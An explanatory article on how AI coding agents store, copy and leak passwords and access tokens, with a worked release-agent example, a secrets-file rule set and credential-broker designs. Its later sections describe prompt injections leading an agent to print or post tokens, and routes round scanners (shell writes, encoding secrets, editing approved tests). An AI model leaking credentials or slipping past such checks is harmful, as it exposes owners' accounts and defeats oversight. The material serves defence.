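# How AI agents store and pass on passwords and access tokens

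## How agents come to keep passwords and tokens in files

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as running a command or calling an online service, until it finishes a task. Some tasks, such as publishing software or querying a customer database, require the agent to show a service that it has permission by presenting a credential, which can be a password, key, token or certificate. People left credentials in files long before agents existed, but agents make this riskier because they read those files, put what they read into text that leaves the machine, and write more files as they work. Researchers have begun to count the credentials that agents leak.

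### What a thief gets from each credential

A secret is a credential, or part of one, that stops protecting anything once others can read it. An agent's secrets are mostly passwords, static keys, access tokens and refresh tokens. They differ in lifetime and in scope, which is the actions and resources a credential allows.

A password usually gives whoever holds it full use of the account. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with giving a password to another program. The program has to store it, typically in readable form, and gains far more access than it needs. The owner can shut that program out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other program using it. A break-in at any of these programs exposes the account.

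A static key, usually called an API key, is a long string that a service issues for a program to use, valid until someone revokes it. *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025), written for Okta, a company that sells login systems, compares these keys with passwords. An owner can revoke one key without affecting the account, can often limit what the key reaches, and can keep multifactor login on for the account. But the keys tend to stay valid for a long time and to end up in logs and source code, and many attackers look for them first after breaking into a system.

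OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program obtain limited access without seeing the user's password. The program sends the user to an authorization server, a login service that the target service trusts. The user logs in there and approves the request, and the server issues the program an access token with a set scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a printing service uses OAuth to fetch someone's photos from a photo-sharing site. Access tokens usually expire soon, so the server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange with the server for new access tokens of the same or narrower scope.

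A refresh token is more valuable to a thief than an access token. Watson (2026) points out in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* that OAuth doesn't specify when refresh tokens expire, although many servers have started to shorten their lifetimes. Netwrix, a security company, surveyed 14 AI tools in *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026). It found that access tokens for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, last about an hour, while the refresh token stored beside them lasts much longer and works from another machine. Anthropic replaces refresh tokens as they are used, so the thief's copy may eventually conflict with the owner's, but the thief will already have had access by then.

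| Credential | Scope | Lifetime | What a thief can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Everything the account can do | Until the owner changes it | Log in as the owner, unless a second login check stops it |
| Static key | Whatever the owner set, often broad | Until someone revokes it, or an optional expiry date | Call the service from anywhere for as long as the key works |
| OAuth access token | What the user approved | Usually short | Act within that scope until the token expires |
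| OAuth refresh token | The same as the original approval, or narrower | No limit in the standard | Keep obtaining new access tokens until someone revokes it or it expires |

Most keys and tokens of this sort are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof. Exceptions include access tokens that Okta's servers can issue to work only from certain network addresses or only for the program that requested them.

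Few agent connections use OAuth, although it looks like the obvious choice. Winterford and colleagues reviewed the published plugins that connect Microsoft's Security Copilot to outside security products and found that 75% supported static keys, 20% a plain username and password, and 5% an OAuth flow. OAuth is also uncommon among MCP servers, small programs that connect agents to tools and data through the commonly used Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. So the secret an agent has to store is more often than not a long-lived one.

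### Why an agent writes things down

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, describe an agent as ordinary software combined with one or more language models, a memory and a set of tools. The tools let it read files, run commands and send emails. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how an agent fixes failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant code, edits it and runs the tests again. After each step, the program adds the tool's output to the context window, the text that the model can see at that moment, and sends this text to the model's provider. If a command prints a password, the password enters the context window too.

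When the context window fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary that may drop details, and each new session starts with a fresh window. If a user gives the agent a token on Monday and starts a new session on Tuesday, the model no longer has the token. Either the user pastes it again or the agent reads it from a file, and most people will prefer the file.

Anthropic describes two ways that Claude Code carries knowledge between sessions. People write instruction files, named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, with build commands and project rules. The agent writes memory files, which are notes to itself about what it judges would help in a later conversation. At the start of every session, the program loads the instruction files and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index, whichever limit comes first. It therefore sends any secret in that part of the index to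 the model's provider every session, even when the task doesn't require it.

### Where the secrets end up

Only some of the files that hold secrets are meant to hold them. The file names below are from Claude Code, except `.env` and `AGENTS.md`, which many tools use.

| File | Who writes it | Meant for secrets? | How a secret gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| `.env` | The developer, or the agent on request | Yes | Someone puts it there for programs to read |
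| MCP configuration: `.mcp.json`, `~/.claude.json` | The developer, by hand or with a setup command | Partly | An MCP server needs a key and the developer pastes it in |
| Saved command approvals: `.claude/settings.local.json` | Claude Code, when the user picks "allow always" | No | The approved command contained a token |
| Memory files: `MEMORY.md` and the notes it indexes | The agent | No | The user asks the agent to remember a login, or the agent notes it down |
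| Instruction files: `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` | People, sometimes from the agent's draft | No | Someone records a working command with the key still in it |
| Session transcripts | Claude Code, automatically | No | Anyone pastes a secret, or a tool reads or prints one |

The conventional place for passwords and tokens is the `.env` file, a plain text file of names and values that a program reads when it starts. Developers know it is sensitive, and many tools warn before it leaves the machine.

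A local MCP server often cannot start without its key. Winterford and colleagues found a GitHub server that stopped with an error when the configuration file lacked one. The project-level configuration file, `.mcp.json`, is meant to be shared through version control, the shared history of a project's files, so a key pasted there reaches everyone who can read the project. Anthropic lets developers write the name of an environment variable in place of the key, and offers a private location for servers whose credentials should stay out of version control. Naming a variable keeps the key out of the shared file, but the agent can still run any command its user could run, including one that prints the variable. Configuration files also collect many services' keys in one place. Netwrix gives an example of a file that holds tokens for a code host, a chat system and a cloud service along with a database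 password, so reading that one file exposes them all.

Saved approvals are easier to overlook. Lakera's *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that when Claude Code asks permission to run a command and the user chooses "allow always", the program writes the exact command, including any token in it, to a settings file so that it need not ask again. The file looks like a list of shell commands, and most developers never open it. Claude Code's newer default mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews most actions, should make such entries rarer, but existing ones remain in the file.

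Transcripts capture the most passwords and tokens. Anthropic's *Claude directory* states that anything passing through a tool is saved in an unencrypted transcript on disk, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. If the agent reads a `.env` file, the transcript will include its contents, so even a developer who handles the original file correctly can have a second copy in a folder they have never looked at.

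Other copies appear outside the agent's own folders. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), a study of add-on packages that give agents new abilities, found credentials in shell history, temporary files, caches and the settings of the version control program Git, though only in a handful of packages. Backups also copy any credentials in the folders they cover. Netwrix found that one coding agent, Cline, keeps its MCP settings in a file that the code editor's sync feature uploads to GitHub.

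### One token, followed from the paste

In a made-up example, a firm keeps its code on GitHub, a hosting service, in several dozen repositories, one per project. A developer sets up a "release agent" to publish new versions of one product. The agent needs write access only to that product's repository.

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes two kinds of token. A fine-grained token can reach only the repositories its owner selects, while a classic token can reach every repository its owner can. GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens, but they cannot yet access its package registry, where this firm publishes its releases. So the developer creates a classic token with write access to repositories and no expiry date. GitHub removes tokens that go unused for a year, but the release agent will use this one every week.

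The developer pastes the token into the chat, and from there it spreads:

1. The message enters the context window and goes to the model's provider. Claude Code writes it to the session transcript and to a history of the user's prompts.
2. The agent tests the token with a command that contains it. The developer picks "allow always", and the command goes into the saved approvals.
3. The agent puts the token in `.env` so that the release script can find it. When the agent edits that file a week later, Claude Code first saves a snapshot of the old version, so that the user can undo the change.
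4. The developer connects GitHub's MCP server and passes the same token as a header, which the setup command saves in the MCP configuration. Anthropic's instructions for this connection call for a fine-grained token, but the classic one is already to hand.
5. Tired of explaining the setup, the developer tells the agent to remember how to log in. The agent writes a memory note.

None of these steps was unusual or required an attacker. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after 30 days by default, but the `.env` file, the approval, the MCP entry and the memory note stay until somebody removes them. Anthropic provides a command that deletes a project's transcripts, memory, snapshots and matching prompt history, but it leaves the project folder, which contains `.env` and the saved approvals. Scanners help only in part. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes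 that they examine stored files, while an agent can also leak a secret through temporary output that isn't saved in a form they could scan. The dependable remedy is to revoke the token, which disables every copy at once but also stops anything else that relies on it.

Later the release agent will hand the user manual, which is part of its work, to a documentation agent. The easiest way to give the second agent access is to send it the token, and agents do send credentials to one another. The documentation agent, whose job is to correct a few pages, can then write to every repository the firm owns. GitHub will record its changes under the developer's name, because anything done with a personal token is attributed to its owner. The service therefore cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the human's, which *Agent Authenticator* lists among the recurring failures in the incidents it examined.

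### From a copy to an incident

A copy on disk harms no one until someone uses it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the path to harm into five stages. ("Tokens" in the title are the fragments of text that a model reads, not credentials.)

- **Introduction.** A reusable secret enters a message, a prompt template, a source file or a tool's configuration. For the release agent, this is the paste.
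- **Propagation.** The model's context, the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
- **Trigger.** Something causes disclosure or misuse. It may be a prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that the model then follows as if it were an instruction. It may also be a malicious tool response or an ordinary mistake by the model.
- **Execution.** The token's authority turns the trigger into reading, writing, deleting or publishing.
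- **Persistence.** A long-lived bearer token goes on working elsewhere, outside the original agent and the firm's controls.

Introduction and propagation depend on where the secret is stored. Kenney and colleagues call them "eliminable by construction" because if no reusable credential enters the model's context or the files and variables the agent can read, most places that would have kept a copy never receive one. Execution and persistence depend on what the credential allows and for how long. Moving the release agent's token out of its reach would not change the number of repositories the token can write to, and the agent could still request a destructive action that the token permits.

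The trigger depends on what the agent reads and how the model responds, so it belongs to neither group. How the token is stored changes only what the trigger can achieve. If the agent does not have the token, an injected instruction to print it fails, but one to delete a branch may still succeed.

Kenney and colleagues work at Corvic AI, which makes a product that keeps credentials away from agents, so they have a commercial interest in the storage half of the chain. To their credit, they state plainly what such a product leaves unsolved. The stages also overlap. A transcript kept for 30 days is a serious risk if the token in it never expires, but nearly harmless if the token expired an hour after the agent received it.

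### Where people disagree

Almost nobody defends the release agent's current setup, but people disagree about which part to change, starting with whether the agent may hold the secret at all. Some would let it keep a secrets file under strict rules, since a file works with every existing service. Others object that text which subverts the agent can also subvert the rules inside it, a point *Agent Authenticator* makes about safeguards in general.

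A broker is a program outside the model that adds the secret to approved requests, so the agent doesn't need to hold it. A broker would have prevented every copy in the list above, provided the developer gave it the token instead of pasting the token into the chat. But the token would still have the same permissions and last as long, so some people prefer to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire within minutes or hours.

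The documentation agent raises a separate problem because it gets its access from another agent, not from the developer. Someone has to define what the credential means, how long it lasts and who can revoke it. The firm, the service that accepts the credential or a standards body could set these rules, or they could be part of the protocol the two agents use to communicate. There is no agreement yet on which.

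## The case for letting the agent keep a secrets file under rules

Keeping a secrets file under strict rules is the repair that changes the release agent's setup the least. The developer has already pasted a token, the agent has put it in `.env`, and the release script reads it from there. The proposal is to keep one such file, specify its location and who may open it, and stop the token from going anywhere else.

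### Why use a file

MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but many tools still ask for a long-lived API key because, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, not every service that people want to connect to an agent supports OAuth. The release agent has a similar problem, because GitHub's package registry doesn't accept fine-grained tokens. A long-lived key has to be stored somewhere between releases, and a file is a practical place because nearly every program can read one.

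Unattended work rules out some of the alternatives. If the release agent publishes at three in the morning, a password manager that requires a fingerprint will hold up the release until someone wakes up. The keychain, the operating system's encrypted store for passwords, can cause the same delay. On macOS, a request to the keychain can halt a program until the user responds, according to the documentation for Electron, a toolkit for building desktop applications. GitHub's command-line tool stores its token in the keychain when it can, but where it can't reach one, as on many build servers, it saves the token in a file that only the owner can read, according to *Credential Storage*, part of the manual for NVIDIA's agent software, NemoClaw.

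A file needs no other software, so there is nothing to install or keep running, and no server whose failure would stop a release. The owner can also open the file and see which keys the agent has.

Pidgin, a chat program, stored passwords unencrypted in a file that only its owner could open. *Plain Text Passwords* defended this choice years before agents existed. Other chat programs scrambled the passwords but could unscramble them automatically, so a thief could too. Pidgin's developers thought this was worse than plain text, because users who believed the file was safe would share it, while anyone who opened Pidgin's file could see that it was sensitive. By default, Pidgin saved no password at all, which its developers considered by far the most secure choice. That default doesn't work for an unattended agent, because nobody is there to retype the password at each login.

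Agents also save credentials even when nobody gives them a place for it. hybrid-memory's *Credential Management (Opt-in)* describes a memory plugin for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. By default, the plugin puts any credentials it finds into the agent's general memory, and the user has to switch on a separate store for them. An order to write a token in one particular place is compatible with the release agent's job, unlike an order never to write it down, because the agent will need the token again next week.

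### Two products that chose a file

The setup command for Docker's agent can save API keys in `~/.config/cagent/.env`. According to Docker's *Managing Secrets*, the command stores the keys in plain text in a file that only its owner can open, and the agent reads them on every run. The agent looks for each key in five places in a fixed order and uses the first value it finds. It checks environment variables before the file, so a build server can supply a key without writing it to disk.

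Older versions of Docker's agent could also read keys from the macOS keychain and from `pass`, a password manager. Current versions can't, and Docker tells people who kept keys there to move them. Users can still replace a key with a reference to an entry in 1Password, another password manager. If nobody has signed in to 1Password, the agent logs a warning and continues with an empty value, so an unattended run would start normally and then fail at its first login.

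NVIDIA moved in the opposite direction. Its NemoClaw runs agents such as OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. An earlier version of NVIDIA's *Credential Storage* describes a plaintext file, `~/.nemoclaw/credentials.json`, that only its owner could open. The setup program would not save keys if the user's home folder was set to a temporary or shared location such as `/tmp`. The manual gave commands for checking and repairing the file's permissions and for deleting the file, and it warned that anyone who could read the file could reuse the keys.

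NemoClaw's secrets file shows how to build one carefully, but NemoClaw no longer creates it. NemoClaw now gives new keys to a broker, a gateway outside the sandbox. When users upgrade, it removes each old entry from the file after confirming that the gateway has it.

In both products, the owner or a setup command writes the file, not the model. Docker states that its agent never receives the keys as input. The release agent would create and update its own file, so it needs more rules than either product has.

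### Controls on who can open the file

Linux and macOS give every file an owner and a mode, a number whose last three digits set the permissions for the owner, the file's group and everyone else. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, with 4 for reading, 2 for writing, and 1 for running a program or entering a folder. Mode 0600 lets the owner read and write a file and gives other accounts no access. Mode 0700 on the folder keeps other accounts out of it. A program has to request these modes, because the defaults are often looser. Trail of Bits found that an MCP server for the design tool Figma saved users' tokens with a default mode that let every account on the machine read them.

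File permissions separate user accounts, but the agent runs under the account of the developer who started it, so the operating system can't tell which of them is opening the file. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* claims only that mode 0600 keeps out other users on the machine. Running the agent under its own account would protect the developer's other files from it, but the agent could still open its secrets file because it needs the contents.

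One rule is to keep the secrets file at a fixed path outside the project folder, because people commit project folders to version control, copy them into container images and attach them to bug reports. A fixed path also lets the other rules name the file exactly. But Trail of Bits points out that malware can look for a predictable path too. Backup and sync programs often copy the whole home folder, so NVIDIA told users to exclude NemoClaw's folder from both unless those systems were approved to hold secrets.

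A `.gitignore` file lists what Git should leave out of a project's history, and Docker tells users to add `.env` to it. Git then skips `.env` when someone adds a whole folder. The list has no effect on files that Git already tracks, and anyone, including the agent, can override it with one option. It also doesn't limit who can read `.env`.

An owner can write instructions such as "never print the token" in `CLAUDE.md`. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that such instructions influence what the model tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. A prompt injection can override them, but they are still the only control over actions that software can't easily recognize, such as describing a password in a message one letter at a time.

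A deny rule is a setting that makes Claude Code itself refuse an action, such as reading a secrets file. Claude Code checks deny rules before the rules that ask for approval or allow an action, so a matching deny rule always overrides them. Claude Code also follows links, so the agent can't get around a rule by creating a link to the file under another name.

Deny rules are easy to get wrong. `Read(.env)` blocks every `.env` file in the current folder and below it, but not one in the parent folder or in another project. A path that starts with a single slash is relative to the project's root, so a rule for `/Users/alice/secrets` doesn't protect the real folder at that location. To block that folder, the owner has to start the path with two slashes, or with `~` for the home folder.

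Even a correct rule covers only Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognizes, such as `cat` and `sed`. It doesn't stop a Python script from opening the file. Claude Code's optional sandbox can close this gap by using the operating system to limit each shell command and every process the command starts. But Anthropic notes that file tools and MCP servers run outside the sandbox, so an owner needs deny rules as well. According to University of Vermont guidance, users can loosen the sandbox's reading limits but can't override a deny rule set by an administrator.

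Claude Code merges its deny rules into the sandbox's limits, so a rule that blocks the release agent's scripts from accessing the secrets file also blocks the release script, which needs it.

A course lecture at UT Austin distinguishes what an agent can access from when it must ask a person for approval. Requiring approval does little for a job that runs at night, when the owner may not be there to give it. Claude Code has a mode for this situation that blocks every action the owner hasn't approved in advance.

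### Controls on where copies go

The controls above protect the original file, but the developer's token had also reached a transcript, a memory note and several settings files. Scanning is the main defense against such copies.

NemoClaw scans an agent's memory writes for secrets. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, a plugin intercepts the agent's file-writing tools before they save to a memory or workspace folder, and compares the text with 14 patterns for API keys, tokens and private keys. If any match, the plugin blocks the write and sends the agent an error listing the matches. The agent can then save the note without the key. NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls* adds that the scanner protects files with certain names, including `MEMORY.md` and `AGENTS.md`, wherever they are.

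Pattern matching works because many services give their keys a recognizable prefix, but a password that somebody made up doesn't have one. NVIDIA also lists two ways to get past the scanner, and both still appear in its newer *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs*. The agent can write to the file with a shell command instead of its writing tool, or it can encode the secret so that the text no longer matches. An agent might do either without meaning to evade the scanner, since writing files from the shell is routine.

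If the owner turns on `redact_secrets`, Docker's agent scans the conversation and replaces anything that looks like a credential in messages to the model's provider, in tool output, and in the model's instructions to tools. This would have kept the developer's pasted token from reaching the provider if the scanner had recognized it, but Docker warns that the scanner misses some credentials. Because the agent also removes secrets from instructions before a tool receives them, the model can't log in by typing a token into a command. A script has to read the token from the file instead, which is the better arrangement anyway.

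### Encryption and the keychain

Encryption at rest makes the file on disk unreadable without a key. This protects the secrets if someone steals a backup or commits the file by mistake, as long as the key isn't stored with it.

The agent has to use the secrets, so it or a program it runs must be able to use the key that decrypts them. Netclaw's *Secrets Management* describes an agent that encrypts its credentials in one folder and keeps the keys in another, both inside `~/.netclaw`. Anyone who copies that whole directory gets both the credentials and the keys. Netclaw therefore also blocks the agent from reading or changing either folder, and this block, rather than the encryption, keeps the agent away from the secrets. The owner could instead type a passphrase each time the agent starts, but then the agent couldn't restart by itself at night.

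The operating system holds a keychain's key and typically unlocks the keychain when the user logs in. Trail of Bits considers keychains far preferable to a plaintext file, even one that only its owner can read. The protection varies by system, though. According to Electron, Windows protects stored secrets from other users but not from other programs run by the same user, while macOS protects them from both. On Linux machines without such a store, Electron encrypts the data with a password written into its own code, the kind of scrambling Pidgin's developers objected to.

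Even the stricter macOS design only limits which programs can read a secret, and an agent can run a program that has access. For example, the GitHub command-line tool's `gh auth token` command prints the stored token, and NVIDIA notes that this works the same way whether the token is in a keychain or a file. An agent with permission to run that command can get the token without opening the keychain itself. A keychain is still better than a file against malware that only searches for files.

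### Inventory and rotation

An inventory lists an agent's credentials, the person responsible for each one, what it allows and when it expires. It doesn't need to contain the secrets themselves. OpenClaw has a format that helps, in which a configuration file gives a secret's location (an environment variable, a file or the output of a command) instead of the secret. Before reading a secrets file, OpenClaw checks who owns it and who can open it. A separate audit command lists plaintext keys that remain in OpenClaw's configuration files. OpenClaw warns that these references don't isolate the agent from secrets, because it can still open any plaintext file within its reach.

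An inventory records a credential's scope, but only the service's own settings can enforce it. The developer's classic token opens every repository the developer can reach, even if the inventory lists it as "one repository only".

Rotation means replacing a credential and revoking the old one, so that a stolen copy stops working. Deleting the secrets file does not revoke the credentials in it. NVIDIA recommends rotation after any suspected exposure and when a machine or account changes hands. OpenClaw loads secrets into memory when it starts and uses those values until a successful reload, so revoking the old key before reloading would break a running agent. The owner should create the new key, save it, reload, check that it works and only then revoke the old one.

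Rotating tokens by hand depends on someone remembering to do it. The agent could rotate its own tokens, but it would then need a credential that can create other credentials, which would be more useful to a thief than the tokens.

### A specification for the release agent

The release agent's file can combine most of these controls. The developer replaces the all-purpose classic token with two narrower ones, each valid for 30 days. One is a fine-grained token that can write only to the product's repository. The other is a classic token, which the package registry still requires. It can only publish packages, though it can publish any package that the developer can.

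The agent then keeps two files in `~/.config/release-agent/`. The tokens go in `secrets.env`, one named value per line. The inventory goes in `inventory.json`, which the agent may read and update freely. Keeping them apart lets the agent check an expiry date without loading a token into its context window. Each token has an inventory entry like this one:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
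| `name` | `PACKAGES_TOKEN` | Matches the name in `secrets.env`, so the inventory needs no secret |
| `service` | GitHub package registry | Shows where the token works |
| `kind` | Classic token | Shows that it works for whoever holds it |
| `owner` | The developer | Names the person who can revoke it |
| `used_by` | Release script, publishing step | Makes any other use a warning sign |
| `scope` | Publish packages | Lets the owner compare the entry with GitHub's settings |
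| `created`, `expires` | 1 and 31 December 2026 | Shows when to replace it |
| `revoke_at` | The token's page in GitHub's settings | Saves a search during an incident |
| `other_copies` | None | Lists anywhere else that needs the new value after rotation |

In the rules below, "software" marks a rule that a program enforces whatever the model does, and "model" marks a rule that holds only if the model follows it.

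| Rule | How it works | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tokens live only in `secrets.env`. | The release script reads no other file. Git ignores `.env` in every project. | Software for the script, model for stray copies |
| 2. Only the owner's account can open the folder and files. | Modes 0700 and 0600. The release script stops if it finds looser ones. | Software, against other accounts only |
| 3. The agent doesn't open or edit `secrets.env` itself. | Claude Code's deny rules. | Software for file tools and common commands, model for scripts |
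| 4. New tokens never pass through the chat. | A save command takes the token from a hidden prompt, or directly from the program that issued it. | Developer and model, who must use the command |
| 5. Only the release script uses the tokens. | The script passes each token to the one command that needs it. | Model |
| 6. The agent never prints, encodes or sends a token, even to another agent. | Written instruction. | Model |
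| 7. If the agent finds a token elsewhere, it reports the file and doesn't repeat the token. | Written instruction. | Model |
| 8. Notes and project files contain no tokens. | Before each write, a program looks for GitHub's token formats. | Software for known formats and file tools, model for the rest |
| 9. At night the agent runs only commands the owner approved in advance. | Claude Code refuses all others. | Software |
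| 10. Expired tokens don't work. | The release script checks the inventory. GitHub refuses the token even if the agent has changed the date. | Software |
| 11. The owner replaces tokens every 30 days, and at once after a suspected leak. | A scheduled reminder arrives a week before expiry. | Owner |
| 12. Backups and sync skip the folder. | The owner excludes it in both programs. | Software, once the owner sets it up |

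Rule 3 takes a few lines in Claude Code's settings:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Read(~/.config/release-agent/secrets.env)",
      "Edit(~/.config/release-agent/secrets.env)"
    ]
  }
}
```

If the developer and the agent follow these rules, each token stays in one file instead of spreading as the first one did. The saved approval, for example, contains only the name of the release script. If a thief gets the publishing token, it expires within 30 days and can't change any code in the firm's repositories.

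A prompt injection would target the rules that rely on the model. Rule 9 limits the damage by blocking unfamiliar commands, but the release agent has to run the project's tests. If the agent can also edit them, the approved test command will run whatever it has written, including two lines that open `secrets.env` and print it.

The developer could close this gap with Claude Code's sandbox, which would keep every shell command from accessing the file. The release script would then have to move into an MCP server, which runs outside the sandbox and whose code the agent must not be able to edit. The agent could ask the server to publish a release but couldn't read the token. But this server would be a broker, even if it were only forty lines long and read the token from a plaintext file.

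## The case for keeping secrets out of the model's reach

Moving the release script into a server that the agent can neither read nor edit removes all of the agent's access to the token. Several companies that build agents or sell password storage think most agents should work this way, and a draft before the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, would forbid giving the model access to credentials.

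A language model receives everything in its context window as the same kind of input and can't set part of it aside as confidential, so it can repeat anything it can read. *Want AI Agents That Don't Spill Secrets?*, by the login software company Auth0, gives the example of an assistant that sends push notifications. The notification service requires a key, so the developer makes the key one of the sending tool's inputs and writes its value into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model gets with every request. The assistant may then reveal the key to anyone who asks about its instructions, or to an attacker who uses a prompt injection. Auth0 recommends removing the key from the tool's inputs, so that the model chooses the recipient and the message while ordinary code looks up the key and sends the notification.

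*The security principles guiding 1Password's approach to AI* (DePriest, 2025) sets this rule for the company's products: "Raw credentials should never enter the LLM context." Following the rule is enough for an assistant that can only call the tools its developer wrote. Auth0 accepts keeping a secret in the same process as the agent, as long as the secret stays out of the context window.

Secrets are harder to keep out of a coding agent's reach because the agent has a shell. *Your coding agent can read your .env file*, by the password manager Bitwarden, describes an agent that responds to a login error as a developer would, by opening `.env`, printing the environment variables or searching the project for `API_KEY`. To protect a secret from an agent like this, the owner has to keep it out of everything the agent's process can read.

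According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the company's hosted agent service, Managed Agents, first ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container (an isolated environment for programs) as the credentials. An attacker using prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to steal the tokens, which would let the attacker start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the environment where that code runs. It chose this over relying on narrower tokens, which would have meant guessing what Claude couldn't do with limited access, even as Claude keeps getting more capable.

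Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, call the usual arrangement "authorization by exposure". To let an agent do something once, the owner gives it a secret that lets it repeat the action. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey the alternatives and call leaving the secret with an intermediary "credential separation". They treat it as one of several controls, to combine with checks on what the agent does.

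### One request through a broker

Suppose the developer gives the fine-grained GitHub token to a broker instead of saving it in `secrets.env`. The developer names the connection `github-release` and configures the broker to send the token only to `api.github.com`, in the authorization header, where web requests usually carry credentials. Publishing a release then takes six steps, which combine features of several brokers.

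1. The model asks to create a release through `github-release` and supplies the version number and release notes. Neither the model nor the agent's process adds a credential.
2. The broker identifies the caller. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe a prototype that asks the operating system which process is calling, so an agent can't just claim to be a different one. Each call also includes a sequence number, a random value and the time, so an attacker can't record a call and send it again.
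3. The broker compares the request with what the developer allowed. CapSeal checks the method (such as reading or creating), the host and the path, rejects any authorization header that the agent supplied, and then checks that the body has the expected fields. If a check fails, it stops without using the token.
4. The broker adds the token and sends the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection.
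5. GitHub replies to the broker, which removes any secrets it recognizes. joe-b-security (2026), in a blog post about building a coding agent, does this by replacing every stored value of eight or more characters with `[REDACTED]` before the text enters the session history.
6. The broker logs the call. According to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Secrets Defence*, the broker made by Infisical, a company that sells secrets storage, records the method, host, path and status but leaves out headers and bodies, where secrets tend to be.

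Step 5 is the least reliable because the broker can only remove values it already has stored. If a service replies with a newly created token, that token reaches the agent. NVIDIA's *Providers* states that the company's broker, OpenShell, doesn't rewrite replies at all. The host check in step 3 therefore has to keep the stored token away from any service that might include it in a reply.

| Party | What it sees | Does it see the GitHub token? |
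|---|---|---|
| Model | The connection's name, the request it wrote and the cleaned reply | No |
| Agent's process | The same, plus the broker's address and usually a session token for the broker | No |
| Broker | Everything | Yes |
| GitHub | An ordinary request with a valid token | Yes |

Kenney and colleagues inspected such a request from inside the agent's process and found no authorization header, although GitHub accepted the request. GitHub still attributes the release to the developer, so only the broker's log records that an agent asked for it.

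The session token is also a credential, but it is less useful to steal. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts a broker beside each agent and notes that an attacker who takes over the agent gets access to the broker but not to the keys. Infisical's session tokens expire, which limits how long this access lasts.

### Where each variant keeps the secret

Many brokers are network proxies, which pass on other programs' traffic and can add credentials to it. Infisical's *Agent Vault* explains that one proxy can cover all of an agent's requests because they leave the machine over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, whether the agent uses an MCP tool, a command-line program or a code library. An ordinary proxy can't add anything to an encrypted request, so Agent Vault poses as the service, using a certificate that the owner has told the agent's machine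 to trust. It decrypts the request, replaces any credential in it and opens a second encrypted connection to the real service.

Some programs won't start without a key, so other proxies give them a fake one. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a sandbox in which an environment variable such as `NOTION_API_KEY` holds a placeholder. Anthropic replaces the placeholder with the real key as a request leaves the sandbox, but only if the request is going to a host on the owner's list. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* reports that this works with the command-line tools of Notion and Sentry, among others.

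The two companies handle mistakes differently. If a request contains a placeholder but goes to a host that the owner hasn't listed, Anthropic sends it with the placeholder still in place. This exposes nothing, but the login fails for no obvious reason. NVIDIA checks both that the program may reach the address and that the credential belongs to that address. If the second check fails, it blocks the request and reports the mismatch.

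A key can leak even if it is sent only to approved hosts. Anthropic can replace the placeholder with the real key in a request's headers, its body or both, and does both by default. It warns that the body is riskier because agents often build it from the material they are working on. For example, a prompt injection could lead the release agent to post the placeholder as a public comment on GitHub. If substitution in the body were on, the proxy would put the real token in that comment.

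A tool server that holds the key makes the authenticated request itself, which avoids the decryption. Anthropic's deployment guide suggests an MCP server that accepts Git commands from the agent and passes them to a program outside the sandbox that logs in. This protects the key only if the agent can't access the program that holds it. If a server runs under the same account as the agent, the agent's shell can open the server's configuration file, and on Linux it can usually read the server's environment variables. 1Password's command-line tool can load the key into the server's process at startup, which keeps it out of the configuration file but not out of the process.

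Other products fetch the secret when a command starts. *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a setup in which the agent writes a reference such as `{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/api-token}}` where the token would go. A wrapper program looks up the token, puts it into the command and runs it. AWS also blocks the agent's direct requests for the secret. But the agent chooses the command, and if that command prints what it receives, the agent could see the token in the output. AWS calls this a "best-effort defense, not a security boundary".

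Bitwarden has a similar wrapper that passes secrets to a script as environment variables. The agent can read the access token that the wrapper needs, and anyone with that token can fetch the same secrets. To limit the exposure, Bitwarden restricts each token to the few secrets that one job needs. Wrapping the whole agent instead of one script exposes more. Vaughan describes a tool called agent-env that loads the secrets and then replaces itself with the agent's process. This leaves nothing in the project folder, but the agent has every secret in memory.

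A file mounted by 1Password looks like an ordinary `.env` file, but 1Password supplies its contents when a program opens it and never writes them to disk. Git can't record the secrets and a stolen disk doesn't contain them, but an agent that opens the file gets them in plain text.

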